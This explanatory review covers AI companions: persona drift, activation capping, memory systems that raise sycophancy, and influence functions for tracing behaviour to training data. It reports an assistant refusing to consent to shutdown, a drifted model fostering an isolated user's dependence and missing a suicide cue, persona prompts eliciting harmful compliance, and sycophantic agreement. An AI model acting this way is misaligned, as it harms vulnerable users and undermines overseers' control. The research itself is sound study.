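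| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

All four features were more common among the popular characters, so many users presumably like them or at least don't mind them. The features could also explain some alarming replies. If the greeting casts the user as a mafia boss's captive, domineering replies are likely from the start, even if the model's training went as planned.

Creators still find it hard to get the behaviour they want. According to Kieserman and colleagues, the tools are opaque, and creators often have to guess what each field does from a character's replies. Some take a misbehaving character offline to rework it, and some warn in the greeting that they don't fully control what it will say. One Reddit user wanted a character that would fall in love slowly, but it proposed after a single compliment. When a character behaves badly, some users blame its creator, while others blame the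 platform or the person chatting with it.

### What owners mean by training a character

*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,374 posts from Character.AI's main Reddit community. GPT-4o-mini labelled the posts and put 1,441 in a category for "training" a character to portray a persona accurately. The true number may be somewhat lower, because in a check on 400 posts, the model assigned 127 to the broader theme that includes this category, while the researchers assigned 108.

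In the posts, some owners write a full paragraph of traits and abilities. Others supply sample dialogue, and one reported that real quotations from a public figure had made his character "kind of a menace". Some believe their own writing trains the character, so a bot that gets single-sentence messages will start replying in single sentences. Others edit a reply until it is closer to what they want and expect the next one to be closer still.

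All of these methods can work, but only by changing the context. An edit, for instance, replaces the old wording in the conversation, so the model continues as if the character had said the new wording. The effect doesn't carry over to a new chat unless the software saves the change. When a character seems to be slowly learning, the model is usually continuing a longer and more consistent text.

Some owners also think that other users have shaped their companion's behaviour. One poster thought that other people had trained the AI to be dominant by typing their wildest fantasies into the chats, and Kieserman and colleagues found users making similar guesses. This could be indirectly true if the company trains its shared model on users' conversations. But there are more obvious sources of dominant characters, since creators often ask for them and romantic fiction is full of them.

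Patterns learned in training sometimes override a character description. One owner specified that a character was 5 feet 3 inches tall and shorter than she was, but the model still wrote that he "towers over" her. Ma and colleagues attribute this to storytelling patterns from the training data. The description mentions his height once, while "towers over" is a stock phrase in romance. A sample line in which he looks up at her might work better than the number, because it gives the model a different phrase to continue from.

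### Why a character fades

Another owner said she had to write a summary every four messages to remind a character that he was not supposed to be nice to her. Researchers call this gradual departure from a model's assigned character **persona drift**.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one proposed cause, attention decay. To compute the next token, a model takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, and the weights in each average add up to 1. As the conversation grows, more tokens compete for the same total. Suppose a description has 200 tokens, each of which gets ten times the attention of an ordinary token, and the conversation has *C* tokens. The description's share is

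$$\frac{10 \times 200}{10 \times 200 + C}$$

After 300 tokens of conversation, the character description gets 87% of the attention, and after 20,000 it gets 9%. A real model computes many such averages at once, each with a different attention pattern, so its behaviour won't follow these percentages. The conversation also supplies examples, so if a companion slips out of character once, the slip stays in the context and makes another more likely.

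*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an early experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with a copy of itself. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues tested seven newer models in conversations of more than 100 rounds. They had each model play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and asked it test questions at different points in the conversation.

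The models gradually lost their characters' knowledge and style, and more often spoke as an AI. On a personality questionnaire, their answers became more like those the same model gave without a character. The decline was steeper when the user asked for practical help, such as recipes and travel plans, than when the user interviewed the character about itself. Every conversation fitted inside the context window, so the character description remained in context throughout.

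The user's lines in these tests came from fixed lists, so they never responded to what the character said. An owner who plays along with Lestat adds more vampire talk to the context, which might slow the fading. But many owners talk to one companion for far more than 100 rounds.

Reminding a model how to behave seems to help. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift in 23 models during long coding sessions and found that it was large in some but did not build up steadily. Restating the instruction brought back the intended manner, but compressing the earlier conversation did not do so reliably. Coding sessions are very different from companion conversations, but the result supports the approach of the owner who kept reminding her character how to behave.

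Where the character is described also matters. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines what happens when a persona is no longer in the system-level instructions but remains in the conversation. It distinguishes between a model that still represents an identity and one that responds as that identity. If an owner describes Nora only in the chat, the assistant may therefore have all the details about her but still answer as itself.

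### The Assistant Axis

In these experiments, the model gradually stopped playing its character and went back to behaving like the default assistant. Some conversations can also make the default behaviour drift, including kinds that people have with companions.

*The Assistant Axis* measures this drift inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers wrote instructions for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had each model answer the same 240 questions in every role, under five different wordings of the role. They discarded answers that did not fit the role, then averaged the model's internal activity over the rest. They did the same for the model behaving normally. The axis is the difference between the normal average and the average of all the roles:

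$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

A reply's position along this direction shows how close the model is to its default character. A related analysis placed evaluators and consultants near the Assistant end, and bards and ghosts at the other end, along with the "romantic" in Gemma.

The researchers checked that the direction affects behaviour by pushing the models along it. When they gave Qwen the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed it away from the Assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

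They then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each subject. The models being tested stayed close to their default when the subject was coding or writing. They moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability or demanded that the model describe its own experience moved them away from the default.

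The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in a reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model seems to respond afresh to each message and to stay away from its default because the user keeps sending the same kind of message, rather than because the effect builds up over the conversation.

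That would also explain why models lose their assigned characters and why they drift from the default Assistant. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker who dealt in inside information. Ordinary requests for explanations moved it back towards the Assistant end, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. Because practical questions move a model towards its default and confessions move it away, a companion could drop its character when a user asks for a recipe and become less cautious when the user is in distress.

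The second kind of drift is more dangerous. In another conversation with Qwen, a simulated user described a trauma and became more and more isolated. Qwen presented itself as the one companion who would always listen. When the user said they would never talk to anyone else again, Qwen promised to stay forever and never ask them to change that, and it missed a possible allusion to suicide.

To limit the movement, the researchers used **activation capping**, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

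$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here *h* is the internal activity at one layer of the model, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5, the formula adds 2 to a position of 3 and leaves a position of 7 unchanged.

Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to elicit them. It did not lower the models' overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the isolated user, the capped Qwen was still supportive but encouraged contact with other people.

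The effect of capping on a commercial companion is harder to predict, because the users were simulated, none of the three models was a leading one even then, and the models in the drift experiment had no character description. A romantic companion may be designed to start far from the Assistant end, and a cap strong enough to prevent harm could also make it sound like customer support. The capped Qwen still accepted the broker's role while refusing or redirecting the unethical requests, which gives some reason for optimism.

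### Harm outside the subject of the description

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can make a model misbehave on others, as the experiments with insecure code showed. Text in the context can have broad effects too. In another experiment in *The Assistant Axis*, researchers gave a model one of the 275 roles, asked it a harmless question, and then made an unrelated harmful request, such as asking how to carry out a ransomware attack.

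Models that had moved further from the Assistant end in their first answer were more likely to comply with the harmful request, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Models near the Assistant end very rarely complied. Distance was only part of the explanation, because the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role even though both were about equally far from the default.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that models given a character complied with harmful requests more often than the same models without one. The difference shrank as the conversation went on and the character faded, so by this measure a companion becomes safer as it loses its character. However, the test used blunt requests, so it would not detect a companion that gently encourages someone to withdraw from their friends.

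These experiments used explicit roles, but examples alone can also convey an identity. Sturgeon and colleagues found that Llama began to answer as a historical figure after reading biographical questions and answers. By analogy, sample dialogue from a cruel character might make a companion cruel about subjects that the samples never mention. But the biographical test measured which identity the model gave, not how harmful its behaviour was, so it doesn't show how much harm examples alone could cause.

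### How regular the effect of a trait is

A creator might expect adding "jealous" to a description to have the same effect everywhere. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistent such effects are, using 57 attributes that ranged from demographics to values and relationships. The researchers asked a model to choose between two answers, changed one attribute in the persona, and measured the change in log odds. The comparison of Nora and Viktor above uses the same calculation, but those two differ in many ways at once.

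The questions covered opinions, decisions and social judgements. Zhou and colleagues put them to seven open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, before and after the training that follows pretraining. The effects mostly kept their direction, but their average size after this training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times what it had been before, depending on the model.

The change also varied across attributes. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three tasks. Still, multiplying every earlier effect by the same number predicted the later effects fairly well, accounting for 64% to 79% of their sum of squares. Using a separate multiplier for each combination improved predictions on new questions by 3.1 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 1.3 in Qwen2.5. The evidence that it helped in the other models was weaker.

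In the three models with a separate version for each stage, fine-tuning on examples seems to change which traits matter most, while preference training scales the traits' effects more evenly. Multiplying all the effects by a single number left 63% to 97% of the error that came from assuming fine-tuning had changed nothing, but only 22% to 31% of the corresponding error for preference training. Part of this difference may arise because small changes are easier to approximate, but in OLMo-3 the two stages changed the effects by similar amounts.

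Zhou and colleagues found that one model's pattern of multipliers was of little use for another. When they adjusted only its overall strength for the second model, the borrowed pattern predicted worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. Rewording the prompt also made an earlier pattern less useful, while changing only the examples often did less harm.

These models are small, and a forced choice between two answers is much simpler than months of conversation, so the results may not carry over to companions. If they do, a creator can expect "jealous" to shift a character's behaviour in roughly the same direction on another model, but not to the same degree. A description that produced mild teasing before a model update could produce behaviour closer to Viktor's afterwards, even if nobody had edited it.

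## How stored memories and user profiles change the answers

Stored memories and user profiles describe the person the companion talks to. Like the character description, which sets out who the companion is, they influence the model as text in its context. But software usually writes them, and the owner may never have read them.

### From a message to a memory

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides a memory system's work into extraction, retrieval and formatting. Suppose the owner from the earlier example tells her companion "I'm getting divorced" and talks about it for an hour.

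During extraction, a language model reads the conversation and writes short notes on what may be useful later, such as "is getting divorced" and "worries about telling her son". The software stores these notes and may merge them with older ones. Mem0, a commercial memory system, stores them as plain text. Zep stores them as a graph, and MemOS adds details such as the period a fact applies to. Some software also condenses the stored information into a user profile, a short summary that it can add to every new conversation.

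Retrieval picks the notes that seem relevant to a new message. Many systems turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between a message *q* and a note *m* is

$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common.

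Suppose a user asks how mortgages work, and the software scores her stored notes for relevance, giving 0.35 to her divorce, 0.12 to her love of baking and 0.08 to her sister in Leeds (the numbers are invented). Software that always retrieves the two highest-scoring notes will send the model the one about baking. A minimum score of 0.3 would exclude it, but would also block notes whose relevance isn't obvious from the wording. The note "is getting divorced" may score low for the question "What shall I do on Sunday?", even if the divorce is why her Sundays are free.

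Formatting puts the retrieved notes into the context, for instance as a bulleted list before the new message. The list can be very short; in one test by Bensal and colleagues, Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 notes, or 47 tokens, per question. The model receives the notes without the conversation they came from, so it has no record of how sure the user was, whether she was joking or what the companion said in reply.

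### Where errors enter

A stored note such as "is getting divorced" may be true in March and false by October, but the system keeps using it until something replaces it. Memory systems differ greatly in how well they handle time. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer questions about long dialogues and another model score the answers. On questions about time, GPT-4o-mini scored 78.5 out of 100 with MemOS, 27.8 with MemU and 1.2 with Mem0. The Mem0 score is so low that the set-up may be partly responsible. Bensal and colleagues got 73.6% right with Mem0 on a multiple-choice version of the same benchmark, which also covers other kinds of question.

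Extraction can also attach a fact or opinion to the wrong person. If the owner types "My sister says she'll never forgive her husband", a careless summary might omit the sister and read "will never forgive her husband", as if it described the owner. Bensal and colleagues found a related error when they relabelled the chatbot's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would extract memories from both. Mem0 typically recorded the user's misconception and the chatbot's correction as one self-contradictory opinion held by the user.

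Some stored memories are guesses. A user who asks five questions about divorce law may be leaving her husband, helping a friend or writing a novel. If the software saves "is considering divorce", nothing in the note marks it as a guess. If the guess is wrong, the error can recur for months instead of affecting only one chat.

### What ChatGPT saved

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about 80 users, who had requested their records under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them. Of these users, 65 had at least one memory. The records contained 2,050 memory entries from 1,058 conversations.

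ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without a detectable request. The other 84 entries followed a message in which the user asked it to remember, save or forget something, and 25 people made at least one such request. The researchers searched for trigger words, so they would have missed requests phrased in other ways. Their examples are all in English, but 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. If the search did not cover other languages, the true share of requested memories is somewhat higher, but it would have to be many times higher for most entries to have been requested.

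The study also reports that 52% of entries contained psychological information, such as a note that a user fears failure when making major career decisions. This category includes desires, intentions and knowledge as well as emotions and beliefs, so "wants to learn Italian" would presumably count. Most entries (84%) were directly grounded in what the user had provided, and some of the other 16% could still be true.

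Health information also appeared in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store such sensitive information unless the user asked. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o did the labelling, and it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on a sample. The participants were regular users with at least 100 conversations each. OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT's memory, so the proportions may no longer hold.

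Dash and colleagues trained open models to reword a question before the user sends it, so that it reveals less about them. More than 94% of the reworded questions prevented a sensitive inference while keeping the original intent. The method would be harder to use with a companion, because users often mention personal details so that the companion will know them.

### Tests with real users' histories

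An accurate memory can still make an answer worse. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using conversations from 38 students at US colleges. For two weeks, the students asked a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask a language model. On average, each student sent 90 messages and had about 34,000 tokens of conversation.

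The researchers then took ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person was in the wrong in all ten. The team rewrote the dilemmas so that any student might plausibly have asked about them, and had five models answer each one with different contexts. Some contexts held a student's whole conversation history, and others held a memory profile that a model had distilled from that history, 5,000 tokens at a time. GPT-4o labelled a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample.

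| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation history, in points | Change with memory profile, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile affected sycophancy far more than the full history it came from. The profile can't have contained more information than the history, so something about its form must matter. It came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may influence sycophancy more than the details about the user do, but the experiment did not test the two separately.

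GPT-5.1 is the important exception, because its results suggest that a model can receive a user's history without becoming more indulgent. However, it was not very strict even without context, finding no fault with the user in 41% of those replies. The paper does not establish why context made no difference.

The results for Llama 4 Scout are less reliable than the others because long contexts sometimes made it write gibberish, and the team had to exclude 38% of the students' histories for that model. Llama also became 15 points more sycophantic after unrelated, machine-written conversations about facts and writing tasks, compared with 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Part of the effect of a history may therefore come from having any earlier conversation in the context.

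In a separate test on political topics, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained a policy with and without a student's history, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding the history made no significant difference on average, but the match improved by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the model had worked out the student's politics very accurately.

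Jain and colleagues mention press reports of much worse outcomes. The *New York Times* reported that a man spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT and became convinced that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. A case like this is a reason to study long interactions, but it can't show how much stored memory contributed.

### When the profile fits the question

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta, who also audited preference data, tested more models in a more tightly controlled experiment. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with one of 953 synthetic users. They gave the messages to fourteen models, varying the material in the context, and counted inappropriate agreement, meaning a failure to challenge a claim that called for correction or doubt.

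| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| Profile of a very different user | +0.35 (not significant) |
| Long conversation with the user | +1.7 |
| Long conversation with a different user | +2.2 |
| Long technical conversation | −1.45 |
| User's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |

The matching profile made every model agree inappropriately more often, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The smallest increases may understate the effect, because models that rarely agreed inappropriately often shifted from mild disagreement to neutrality on a finer scale of agreeableness, and the main measure does not count that shift.

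The long technical conversation, made up of mathematics, science and coding, slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, so length alone does not explain these results. A personal conversation increased inappropriate agreement even when it was somebody else's. In a further test, inappropriate agreement still rose by 2.4 points when personal messages made up only about a tenth of the long conversation. The models may be responding to a sociable style of conversation as well as to facts about the user.

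The profile had less influence when more text separated it from the latest message, as with a character description in a long chat. It added 6.97 points when the message followed it directly, 3.87 when a long technical conversation came between them, and 1.82 when the user's own conversation did. In the last case, the conversation may already have contained much of the same information. A profile may therefore affect a companion most at the start of a new chat, unless the companion's software keeps inserting memories next to the latest message.

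A few of the profiles describe people who find disagreement uncomfortable, which could encourage a model to agree, and others describe people who welcome being shown wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored the profiles on openness to disagreement and found that it made only a small difference. The wording of the user's message mattered much more. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when she seemed open to it.

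### What extraction leaves out

Bensal and colleagues found that a few notes about a user did more damage to a model's answers than the full chat history, which suggests that the problem is not simply that the model knows too much about the user. They built a benchmark called MIST from questions about science, medicine and everyday morality. For each question, two language models acted out a conversation in which a user expressed a misconception that pointed to a wrong answer. The model under test then received the question alone, with the whole conversation, or with notes that a memory system had made from the conversation.

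Their main measure counts only answers that the model got right on its own:

$$\text{sycophancy} = P(\text{user's wrong answer} \mid \text{right answer without context})$$

The table gives this rate for GPT-5.2.

| What came with the question | Science and medicine | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
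| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

On its own, GPT-5.2 answered about 190 of 200 moral questions correctly. It switched to the user's wrong answer on about 11 of those when given the full conversation, and on about 78 when given Mem0's notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched on 1.6% of the questions it had first answered correctly when given the conversation, and on 40.2% when given Mem0's notes.

In a hypothetical case, a user tells her companion that reading her husband's messages is fine because he owes her honesty. The companion disagrees, and they argue. The software then saves "believes spouses have no right to private messages". When she asks a month later whether a friend should read their partner's email, the model's context contains her opinion but not the argument against it.

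The experiments support this account, at least for Mem0. Its sycophancy rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the chatbot in the conversation had supported the user's misconception and 42.1% when the chatbot had criticised it. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user said they accepted the criticism. With Zep, the rate was 24.8% after support and 15.7% after criticism, which suggests that its notes retain more of what the chatbot said. If a user is persuaded but never says so, the stored memory may still contain their old opinion.

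Bensal and colleagues identify extracting notes from the conversation as the main cause of the increased sycophancy, and the notes' brevity doesn't seem to be the reason. Summaries of the conversation produced less sycophancy than the notes at every length they tried. The wording around the memories also mattered. On the moral questions, the sycophancy rate with minimal wording was 12.6% for the full conversation and 27.7% for the extracted notes. With the wording used for memories, the rates rose to 21.4% and 31.2%, so presenting even the full conversation as a set of memories increased sycophancy.

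The moral results need careful interpretation because a model may answer by the user's own standards as a way of being helpful. The benchmark counts this as an error because its source dataset excludes widely disputed norms. The conversations are also synthetic. When raters saw a sample of the moral conversations, most of them judged 76% to be at least partly realistic, compared with 94% of real chats.

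### Personal details where they do not belong

A memory can also make an answer worse when the question has nothing to do with the user's opinions, a problem Hu and colleagues call over-personalisation. Their benchmark has 1,700 questions based on long dialogues from 20 speakers, and some of the questions call for no personal reference. For example, a user who often talks about cooking might ask for the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, and a good answer would not mention cooking.

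The table gives some of the scores for GPT-4o-mini, where 100 is best. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the simplest of the four methods, looks up stored text without organising it much first.

| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Resisting false facts | Rejecting invented memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 81.0 | 68.5 |
| RAG | 77.6 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 44.4 | 22.2 |
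| MemOS | 42.7 | 39.2 | 23.4 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.8 | 22.3 |

The first column exaggerates the problem, because a model with no memory has no personal details to bring in and can hardly fail. The other two columns are more informative. For the last one, the researchers altered real memories to make plausible false ones and tested whether the model would confirm them. Access to true memories made GPT-4o-mini more likely to accept the false ones. A companion with a long history might agree that it remembers a trip to Rome when its owner had only told it about Venice.

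Part of the cause is that memory systems usually return notes even when a question is unrelated to earlier topics. In these cases they retrieved many notes, most with low similarity scores. The models also gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after the researchers corrected for length. A stricter minimum similarity score would not fully solve the problem, because some questions only appear to concern the user's interests. For these, the similarity between MemU's notes and the question averaged around 80%.

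Hu and colleagues judge the models by standards that suit a general assistant. A companion AI user might enjoy a joke about cooking in an explanation of HTTPS, since she chose a product that is supposed to know her, but she probably wouldn't enjoy a reminder of her divorce.

### Why the results are so far apart

Sycophancy increased by 45 points in one study and 7 in another, but the studies measured it differently. Jain and colleagues checked whether a reply to a personal dilemma suggested any fault at all. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked whether the model challenged doubtful claims about facts, morals, the user's work, the nature of AI and oneself. Bensal and colleagues counted only cases where a right answer changed to one particular wrong answer.

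The age of the models explains some of the difference. The newest models in Meta's test included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and some models hardly ever agreed inappropriately without a profile. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was in both studies, and its rate of inappropriate agreement rose by 45 points with the students' profiles and by no more than 21.4 with Meta's, so the choice of test must also have a large effect.

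The instruction to personalise is a more likely reason for the larger increases than the difference between real and synthetic users, although the kind of question may matter too. The dilemmas in the study by Jain and colleagues were unrelated to the students whose profiles the models received, and in Meta's test, a profile unrelated to the message had almost no effect. Nobody has run both tests with the same profiles and instructions.

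MIST shows that newer models can still be vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often adopted the user's view in that test, whereas the behaviour of its larger relative Opus 4.6 barely changed when it received a profile in Meta's test. The two tests present the user's view differently. Meta's messages state the doubtful claim openly, so the model can recognise it as something to correct. In MIST, the question is neutral and the misconception is in the notes, where a model may take it as background.

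The four studies did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which were both in the FIGS experiment on instructions, so they don't show how those models respond to memories. They also did not test a commercial companion, where the context holds a character description as well as memories. A description of a devoted partner might add to the effect of a profile, and one of a plain-spoken nurse like Nora might reduce it.

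### What memory is good for

Memory also stops a companion from asking a divorced woman about her anniversary, and some systems recall past conversations well. In tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored 77.9 out of 100 with MemOS and 48.7 with RAG on questions about long past dialogues.

Accurate memories can also help a model correct its answers. In MIST, when the user had been right about a moral question that the model got wrong on its own, the model corrected its answer in 86.7% of cases with Mem0's notes, 87.0% with MemOS's notes, and 72.3% with the full conversation.

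These figures come from very few cases, because GPT-5.2 got only about ten of the moral questions wrong on its own. On science and medicine, the rates were between 38% and 43%, with little difference between notes and conversation.

Measuring sycophancy in single answers also doesn't show how personalisation affects people over time. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of each person's earlier sessions. Another's received a description of the person based on a long questionnaire, and a control group's kept nothing between days.

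People felt closer to the chatbot over the days and rated it as more competent and useful, but these changes were about the same in all three groups. Personalisation did not significantly affect how much people regretted sharing information or how many of the chatbot's impossible suggestions they accepted. People in both personalised groups did notice the personalisation, since they felt that the chatbot knew them better.

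The number of personal details in the messages rose faster in the memory group, although its members did not report more intimate conversations. If that holds up, memory and disclosure could reinforce each other, because people who disclose more give the software more to store. On the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions to personalise may explain the difference.

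The study had no group without a chatbot, so some of the change over five days may reflect growing familiarity with the task. The researchers chose the topics and told the chatbot not to speculate about users beyond the information it had. Five short sessions are also very little compared with months of companionship. The findings don't contradict the experiments on sycophancy, because the study did not measure whether the advice was too agreeable.

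### Remedies that researchers have measured

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, the most consistently sycophantic system in their tests. They also checked recall, to make sure that a change didn't reduce sycophancy simply by making the memory useless.

| Change | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Sycophancy, morality | Correct answers on recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
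| Warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Taking notes on the chatbot's messages too | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summarising the conversation instead of extracting notes | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best, probably because they recorded what both sides had said. But the researchers had no method for updating old summaries and expect contradictions to build up over a long history. Mem0 wrongly attributed the correction to the user, as described earlier, because it took notes on the chatbot's messages. The researchers think it is more promising to keep both opinions and record who held each.

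Remedies for over-personalisation have been less successful. Hu and colleagues tested five, including prompts that make the model judge whether a memory is relevant and methods that condense the notes before the model uses them. The stronger ones improved scores by up to 20% but often reduced recall, by as much as 8.5%. Those that preserved recall improved scores by at most 6.7%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose withholding the profile when a message calls for factual correction or disagreement. They did not build a filter to do this, but their comparison suggests that a perfect one would remove the whole average increase of 6.97 points. A filter that missed a fifth of the relevant messages at random would leave about 1.4 points.

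Those messages would be hard for a companion to recognise, because owners mix facts with feelings. An owner who asks, "He cheated, so I'll get the house, won't I?" needs accurate information about the law, in a reply that draws on some knowledge of what she has been through. A developer could have the model answer the legal question without the profile, then use the profile only to choose the tone. Jain and colleagues suggest a related check, in which the system compares its reply with one written without any context. None of these studies tests either approach.

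## Tracing a behaviour back to the data behind it

A developer who suspects that a memory caused a bad reply can delete the memory and generate the reply again, which takes seconds. The same test is much harder with a training example, because training has spread its effect across the weights.

Suppose a companion answers "I'm getting divorced" with "Good. Now you only need me", although nothing in its character description or memory suggests possessiveness. The developer wants to know which training examples made that reply likely. The direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected examples and measure how much less likely the reply becomes.

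Testing each suspicion then requires a full training run. Open Character Training ends with fine-tuning on 12,000 texts, so testing every text separately would take 12,000 runs. Because training involves chance, two runs on identical data produce slightly different models, so the developer would have to repeat each run to detect a small effect. Even then, if 200 texts contribute to the same possessiveness, removing any one of them hardly changes the reply, and the developer could wrongly conclude that none of them had an effect.

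Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the result of retraining without retraining the model for every example. This field is called **training data attribution**.

### Influence functions

An **influence function** estimates an example's effect from the finished model. It starts with two gradients. The gradient of a reply's log-probability is a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the log-probability rises as that weight increases. The training example has a gradient too, and the formula combines them:

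$$\text{influence} = \nabla_\theta \ln p(\text{reply})^{\top} \; H^{-1} \; \nabla_\theta \ln p(\text{example})$$

*H* is the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Where the loss curves sharply in some direction, one more example can't move the weights far that way, because doing so would raise the loss on the rest of the data too much. Multiplying by the inverse of *H* accounts for this.

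Take a model with two weights. The reply's gradient is (1, 0.5), the example's is (0.8, −0.2), and *H* has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The example pushes the first weight up by 0.8, but the curvature of 2 halves this to 0.4. It pushes the second weight down by 0.2, and the curvature of 1 leaves that unchanged. The effect on the reply is

$$1 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times (-0.2) = 0.3$$

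The result is positive, so the example made the reply more likely. In a training set of 1,000 examples, adding a second copy of the example would raise the reply's log-probability by about 0.3/1,000, or 0.0003, and removing the original would lower it by about the same amount.

The full Hessian for a model with 52 billion weights would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it, for instance by treating each layer separately.

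The formula also assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of the loss, which is not true of large language models. According to Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, it instead approximates how the finished model would shift slightly to fit the example better while its weights and other outputs stay close to where they were. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats influence as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of retraining without it. An influence function could miss the effect of an early example that changed the whole course of training.

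### Datamodels

The alternative is to retrain many times but learn about every example from the same runs. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained image classifiers on random halves of a training set and recorded how confidently each one classified a particular test image. They then fitted a formula that predicts this result from the list of training images alone:

$$\text{predicted result} = a_0 + \sum_{i \in S} a_i$$

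Here *S* is the half used for training, and *a*ᵢ is the estimated effect of including image *i*. The fitting method sets most effects to zero, on the assumption that most training images don't matter for a given test image.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the predictions for new random halves of the training set correlated with the actual results at more than 0.99. For half of the test images, the method also identified fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training images whose removal made the model misclassify the test image.

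This required training 300,000 models, which was feasible because each took 17 seconds. If fine-tuning a companion took a day, the same number of runs would take one machine more than 800 years.

Adding up separate effects can also give wrong predictions. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) has an example with four groups of training data, in which an outcome occurs only if the training set includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. Suppose groups 1 and 2 are romance novels, groups 3 and 4 are dialogues with controlling characters, and the outcome is a possessive companion. All four groups play equal parts, so they get equal scores, and any two of them add up to the same prediction. But a model trained on two of the groups would be possessive only if one group was novels and the other was dialogues.

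### Role-play and statements about being an AI

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, were the first to apply influence functions to language models with tens of billions of weights. They took replies from an early version of the company's assistant, including some in which it seemed to play a misaligned AI, and searched part of the pretraining text for the passages that had most influenced those replies.

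A user asked the assistant to consent to being shut down. It refused and said that it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 52 billion weights, the training passage that most influenced this reply came from a science fiction novel in which the computer Hal tells the crew how much it enjoys working with them. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert, and a third described a day with chronic illness as an argument between parts of the body. These passages share few words with the reply, but they are all about carrying on despite the prospect of an end.

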